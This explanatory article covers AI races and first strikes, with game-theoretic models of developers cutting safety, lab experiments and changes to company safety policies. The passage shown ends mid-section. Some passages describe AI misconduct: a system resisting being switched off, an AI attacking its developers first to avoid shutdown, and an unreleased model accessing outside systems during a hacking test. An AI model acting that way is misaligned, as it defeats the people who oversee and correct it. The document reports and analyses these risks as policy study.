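# AI Competition and Catastrophe: The Arguments, the Case for Striking First, and the Objections

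## What do "AI race" and "first strike" mean?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states speed up the development of artificial intelligence because they fear a rival will develop more advanced systems first. A first strike is an attack that aims to disable a rival before it can act. Writers on AI risk have brought together these ideas, one from technology policy and the other from nuclear strategy, because speeding up and attacking are the two obvious responses for a government that expects a rival to gain an irreversible advantage. Much of the debate concerns AI more capable than anything now in use, so it relies heavily on definitions and simple models of how rivals behave.

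### The prize and the hazard

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

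Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, which is better at that research. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. In a race, it might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

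A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The holder might be a government, a company, or an AI system that nobody controls. Writers disagree about whether anyone could gain such a lead, but the fear that a rival will gain one can drive a race even if it is impossible.

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they built. The systems need not be malicious or conscious. Rendall and colleagues worry most about a system that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources they need. Such a system would also have reason to resist being switched off, since that would prevent it from achieving almost any goal it had. A developer can therefore win the race and still lose control, which would leave it no better off than the losers.

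### Companies and states

Companies race for customers and investment, while states race for military and economic power. Governments could, in principle, impose the same rules on all the companies, but states have no authority above them, which is why Rendall and colleagues think a race to the bottom on safety is harder to regulate between countries than within one. The two races also intensify each other. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, argue that domestic rules would make the country fall behind its competitors.

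In late 2026, the contest for the most capable model is largely among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, by contrast, dozens of firms have competitive models, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan. The American leaders are close together. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November 17 ranking that combines tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon not far behind at 60 points. The order depends on the index used. On a different one, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's previous flagship two points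 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

How far China is behind also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Even at its peak, the model was weak at hacking. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated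 corporate network, while the best American models got to step 28.5.

The gap may now be growing. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers, and American developers have become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one. People quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power.

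In a race in the strict sense, each side hurries because it fears the other, and competition of this kind is not yet a race. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program to reach AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. China's leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They worry that it may start trying if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

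### Two games

Game theorists use small tables to show how rivals can reach an outcome neither wants. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, A and B are two AI developers, and each must choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

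| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 from restraint and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both restrained. Both racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player gains by changing only its own choice. A promise of restraint does not help unless something enforces it, because each side would still gain by breaking its word.

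The stag hunt takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. The table can be adapted to show a stag hunt between AI developers just by swapping the payoffs for joint restraint and for racing against a restrained rival. Developers might see the payoffs this way if they think that even the winner of a race would probably lose control of what it built.

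| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on B's. If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 2 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Joint restraint and a race are therefore both equilibria. There is also a third, unstable equilibrium in which each side chooses at random. Both sides prefer joint restraint, but either may race because it doubts that the other will show restraint.

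Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint gives 2*p* and racing gives 1 + 2*p*, so racing is better however much A trusts B.

The threshold in the stag hunt rises as the outcome of holding back alone gets worse. Suppose that a side that holds back while its rival races ends up under a decisive advantage, and that this is worth −20 to it rather than 0. Holding back is then the better choice only if *p* is above 21/22, or about 95 percent. Two rivals who both want to stop may then keep racing because each is only 90 percent sure that the other will stop.

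A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt can be hard to tell apart in practice. The heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks these companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But a player in a stag hunt would be just as reluctant to stop alone. The difference is that a company in a stag hunt would stop if it were certain that its rival had stopped, while a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going.

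### Striking first

Strategists classify first strikes by motive. A government strikes preemptively when it believes a rival is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, as Egyptian troops massed in Sinai. A government strikes preventively when it expects a rival to become stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. It may face no immediate threat, but it expects to be worse off if it waits.

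A first strike works only if it disables the victim. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 to put the US Pacific Fleet out of action before it could interfere with Japanese conquests in Southeast Asia. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a first strike. The United States strengthened its own from 1960 with Polaris missile submarines, which the Soviet Union could not destroy because it could not find them. Nuclear deterrence rests largely on the fact that neither side gains by striking first when both can retaliate.

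Most of this vocabulary comes from the Cold War. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too and everyone ends up more exposed. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed a version involving surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar will. The burglar knows this and so has more reason to shoot, and the householder knows that too. Their situation is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but either one loses by cooperating alone. Here, the one who holds fire alone loses very badly.

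The arguments about AI came later. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the decisive advantage a central concern. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams that give up some safety to build AI faster.

### The five arguments

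Five arguments lead from rivalry over AI to catastrophe.

1. Rivals cut safety. Testing and safety research take time, so a developer that fears losing its place does less of them, and whoever finishes first is more likely to have built something it cannot control.
2. Competition hands control to machines. Companies, armies and governments that delegate decisions to AI outdo those that keep people in charge, until people depend on the systems too heavily to take the decisions back.
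3. States attack rival AI projects. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage sabotages or bombs the rival's data centers, and the rival retaliates.
4. AI undermines nuclear deterrence. AI might help one side to find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down the missiles that survive, and automated warfare would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Even a mistaken belief that a disarming strike had become possible could make states quicker to fire.
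5. AI systems attack first. A system whose goals conflict with those of its developers may expect them to shut it down, and they may expect it to resist. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma: people and the system might each have reason to move first, although each would rather cooperate. Similar reasoning could apply between two AI systems.

Cutting safety or handing over control could lead to catastrophe in peacetime, through ordinary commercial decisions. The argument about attacks on AI projects starts with a hostile act between states, which might be a cyberattack well short of war, and most of the danger lies in escalation from there. In the deterrence argument, the catastrophe is a nuclear war. An attack by AI systems would also be a conflict, but it could begin without a war between states.

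## Does competition make AI developers less careful?

How much safety a developer gives up to stay ahead depends on how many rivals it has, what the rivals know about each other, and who suffers when something goes wrong. Researchers have studied these conditions mostly with mathematical models, and lately with games played by people and language models. Since 2025, the two leading AI companies have revised their safety rules, partly with rivals in mind.

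### Why the leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

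A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ. The laggard's AI would then work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most that much from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better for the laggard when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the leader cannot be more careful than Δ/*e* without giving the laggard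 a reason to overtake, and it has no reason to be less careful, since it is already winning. Its safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes full precautions. When the enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.6, the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win, and conceding is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the laggard could win with a safety of almost 0.5, while conceding would be worth only 0.4, so it would do better to overtake.

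The more capable team still wins, but pressure from the less capable team makes the winner's AI more dangerous. This is bad for both teams unless enmity is at its maximum, when the less capable team gets nothing whether or not the winner's AI is safe. The exact numbers depend on two strong assumptions: each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead.

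### More rivals and better information

Extra teams usually make things worse in this model because they narrow the lead. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The average gap between the best two teams is then µ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. This gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

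Knowledge can also raise the risk of disaster. The table below gives that risk under the model's formulas when enmity is 1 and µ is 2. This value of µ means that capability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
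| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that does not know how it compares with its rivals has little reason to take risks, because a small cut in safety will probably not change who wins and makes the team's own AI more dangerous if it does win. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks. If all the teams know that the top two are almost level, the leader has to cut its safety drastically to stay ahead. Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

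Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, two states compete and luck affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness controls how much a lead improves a state's chances. If the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety when they discover that they are close. They found that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. In the case they plot, the second effect starts to outweigh the first at a decisiveness of 6, where a state that is 0.3 ahead after precautions are subtracted wins about 86% of the time.

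Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical example in which public knowledge of a close race sped it up, and another in which ignorance did. The United States gave its satellite program a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Both effects are therefore possible, but the examples were picked to illustrate the model, so they aren't evidence of which effect is more common. Public rankings show that the leading American AI companies are close together. If the model is right, whether that openness is dangerous depends on whether a small lead would be enough to win.

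Theorists disagree more sharply about the effect of the number of rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every developer ends up with a product, looser restrictions make the product stronger, and the most reckless developer alone determines the risk of catastrophe. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the developers end up equally reckless. But the benefit of taking slightly more risk than the others is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This factor falls from 0.25 for two developers to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because one developer's small step is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals. As long as the developers value winning less than they fear catastrophe, the risk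 in this model is highest with two developers and lowest with one.

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors got the opposite result from different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom if it arrives. One way to see why is that the resources a firm puts into safety make its own AGI safer, and the more rivals it has, the less likely its AGI is to come first.

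Competition can also delay deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms may deploy AI too early if being first brings a large advantage, but may also wait too long, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiments than run its own. They found premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### Racing at a loss

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm expects to benefit from someone reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the firm expects to be worse off if someone does, but it races anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

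A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which each firm loses 10, and otherwise gives one firm a prize worth 10. With two equal firms, each expects 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10, a gain of 0.5. With five, each expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10, a loss of 1.6. A firm that quits while the other four continue faces the same disaster with no chance of the prize, so it expects to lose 3. Each firm therefore does better by racing, although all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from the theory of investment under uncertainty and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

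Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. A government that limits computing power to slow a race could therefore make a small industry more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the problem is due to competition. In Gan's model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from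 a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition at whatever level would make companies move that fast, so the model's results are not forecasts.

The companies hurry partly because they want to beat each other and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates. Gan attributed 65% of the extra risk to the wish to win, averaging over two ways of doing the calculation. The figure fell to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 25% rather than 75%. Competition is a large part of the problem on either assumption, but a company with no interest in winning would still be too careless if others bore most of the harm.

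### An AI race in the laboratory

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people do. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant ran a company racing another to develop a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, so players could not plan for the last one. Races lasted nine rounds on average.

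The company that had gone farther won 100 points, but it could then lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by its group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group that had played Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of ending with nothing. The losing company always kept what it had earned during the rounds.

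The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not fit them to the results. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Instead, people played Unsafe almost equally often at 60% and 90%, and their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later to see whether a bigger difference would appear at lower risk.

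They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had played Unsafe. People who played Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and barely (*p* = 0.048). When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, and players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns after the fact, so another experiment needs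 to test them. The patterns are also correlations, and because each choice depends on the whole history of the race, one round's move may not have caused the next.

Every participant had a rival, and the experiment varied the risk but not the rivalry, so it cannot show that people would have been more careful alone or with a smaller prize for winning. A setback also cost the winner its earnings but harmed nobody else, whereas the arguments about AI concern disasters that hit everyone. And the players were members of the public playing for small stakes, with no board, regulator or reputation to worry about. The game does suggest that carelessness can spread by imitation, so when one company cuts corners, the response it provokes may matter more than the harm it does directly.

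*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models from Google between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54%, but no single factor predicted its choices well, whereas the best predictor of people's choices was their rival's last move.

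These rates are hard to interpret as attitudes to safety. When Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Small changes in the instructions also affected the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was more likely to play Unsafe when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the researchers described the company's executive as willing to take big risks, it was more likely to play Unsafe when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, so the experiment does not settle the theorists' disagreement about the effect of having more players.

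### What the companies have changed

Both of the leading AI companies have safety policies that take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its models and how it guards against them. When it released the second version in April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) still objected to the clause. It allows OpenAI to lower its standards in response to a rival's actions, and OpenAI itself judges whether the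 conditions are met.

Anthropic went further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of capability. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company's reason, quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to the reasoning in Polborn's model, where a developer that holds back loses the race and makes nobody safer.

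The new policy replaced a firm rule with more disclosure. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 provides for regular risk reports, outside review and a public roadmap of safety work. It also has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" and separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do on its own.

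Safety testing also appears to have become shorter. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that, according to press reports, OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligent AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to new products. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI later that year, wrote in January 2025 that even if a lab wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed all of them to speed up.

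### Did competition cause the changes?

Anthropic's case is the best documented, because the company gave competition as a reason. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. That account deserves some suspicion, because pressure from rivals is a more flattering reason for weakening a promise than finding it too burdensome to keep. Anthropic also said it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, which had not happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought blaming competitive pressure was an oversimplification but not wrong. He added that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting such promises from any company.

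The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. Its clause on rivals describes what the company might do, which shows that OpenAI expects competitive pressure but not that it has given in to it. OpenAI may have shortened its testing because it was in a hurry, but it has also automated much of the work, and faster tests are not necessarily worse. Judging whether they are worse would require knowing whether they missed dangers that longer tests would have caught. Of the former employees, Adler explicitly blamed the race, while Leike complained about priorities that a company without close rivals might share.

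Companies do not always give way to competitive pressure. In August 2026, with the race as close as ever, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it did so after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test of its hacking abilities. The company tightened its controls and began another revision of the *Preparedness Framework*. This conflicts with the idea that a company in a close race can never slow down. It fits better with a weaker claim, that companies stop for dangers they have seen but neglect those they only expect.

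### Competing on safety

Some people in the industry think that competition can make AI safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks of a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it so as not to look worse. Anthropic designed its safety policy with this in mind, and still says that the governance of AI risks should be "exportable". This seems to have worked at first. OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. But governments were pressing for such policies at the same time, so competition may explain less of the imitation than it seems to. A company that copies a rival's stricter rules may also follow if the rival later loosens them.

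Customers give companies another motive to be careful, since few businesses want an AI system that leaks their data or deletes their files. Competition therefore rewards safety that customers can see. It rewards protection against rare disasters much less, because customers cannot observe that protection and most of the benefit goes to other people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a broader reply in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that companies have raced to the bottom on safety many times, including American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators, and that regulation dealt with the problem. Such races happen when companies can leave others to pay for accidents, and they end when the law makes companies pay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, but separately in each industry. Makers of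 self-driving cars, for example, have good reason to be careful because their crashes are visible and they can lose their permits. On this view, there is no single AI race to stop, and each industry's regulator can deal with the race in that industry.

Laws of this kind have begun to affect the developers of the most advanced models too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. But neither California nor the European Union can impose its rules on a developer in China that does no business in its territory.

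Steamboat boilers exploded for decades before the US Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. Lawmakers could learn from the accidents because each one killed a limited number of people. If the first serious accident with advanced AI were an irreversible loss of control, regulation would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an accident is unlikely, partly because they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people to notice and correct problems. They therefore disagree with those who fear a race more about whether mistakes with AI will be small enough to learn from than about how companies behave.

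*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as they were. The estimate fell below 10% with practical safeguards in place, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons stayed above 10%. The definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include any financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI.

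## Can rivals stop racing if all of them fear disaster?

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still think a race is unavoidable, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once the American and Chinese governments understood what superintelligence could do, each would fear that falling a few months behind meant falling behind for good. An arms control treaty probably wouldn't last, because either government could break it and pull ahead before the other caught up.

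Later versions of the argument contrast AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them. But if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage as soon as it works, building it has the same effect as using it, and the loser can't retaliate. Others argue more simply that stopping alone would hand China an enormous advantage. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gave this reply when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites his article as an example of the prevailing view, which the paper rejects.

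These arguments assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but that is true only if each side would keep racing even after its rival stopped.

### When the shared cost is large enough

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this condition holds in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organization RAND. In their model, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the harm they expect from a riskier AGI.

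Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries are careful, each has an expected payoff of 60, halfway between winning and losing. A country that accelerates alone has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76, minus the cost. The table gives a country's expected payoff when the cost is 10 and when it is 25.

| What the countries do | Cost of 10 | Cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
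| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| This country is careful alone | 34 | 19 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is careful (66 rather than 60) or accelerating (50 rather than 34), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 25, accelerating against a careful rival yields only 51, so joint restraint and a race are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

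Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below this gain and a stag hunt if *c* is above it.

If its rival accelerates, a country does better by 16 in both columns if it accelerates too, however bad the disaster would be, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. Fear of disaster therefore helps only if a country thinks its rival may hold back. Holding back gains *c* − 16 if the rival also holds back and loses 16 if it doesn't, so a country should hold back when it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above 16/*c*. The trust required falls as the disaster gets worse, from a 64% chance when *c* is 25 to 16% when *c* is 100.

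Countries can also change course before AGI arrives. In a second version of the model, they choose again each round, and *p* is the probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from AI. If *C* is what each earns per round when both are careful, and *F* is what a country earns per round by accelerating alone, restraint is stable when *C* − *F* is greater than ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (16 − *c*). Suppose *c* is 10, the cost that made the single choice a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more. Restraint gets harder as AGI approaches, unless the countries fear it enough to be in a stag hunt.

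A threat can have some of the same effect. The countries might agree that if either accelerates once, both will accelerate from then on. The threat works if AGI is distant enough and both countries earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by accelerating together. That is plausible if racing wastes money on duplicated effort, but not if faster progress brings in customers for everyone.

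### How likely does doom have to be?

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI experts, had argued for years that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. A short calculation makes the point. Count the present situation as 0, winning as a gain of *W* and doom as a loss of |*D*|, and let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes doom. If the rival has stopped, building superintelligence is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*| and stopping is worth 0. Stopping is better when

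*q* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold is 50% or higher only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

The value of losing the race does not appear in the formula because neither side loses if both stop. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind for good therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however strong it is, but it does raise how much a side must trust its rival before it stops. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing. At a 12% chance of doom, a side should stop only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will stop too. At a 20% chance, the threshold falls to 44%.

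Whether a rival stops racing depends largely on how bad disaster would be relative to how good winning would be, a ratio nobody can measure. People who count extinction as the loss of all future generations will put the ratio far above nine. A leader who expects superintelligence to end disease and permanently secure the country might put it at two, and would then race at any risk of disaster below a third.

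### When only the laggard races

These calculations treat the rivals as equals. Roussel and colleagues instead gave one of two states a lead. Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, with no risk. A state that pauses can still win, so a pause in this model is closer to slow, perfectly safe development. Racing against a rival that pauses gives a state the equivalent of 0.15 in extra capability. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of that.

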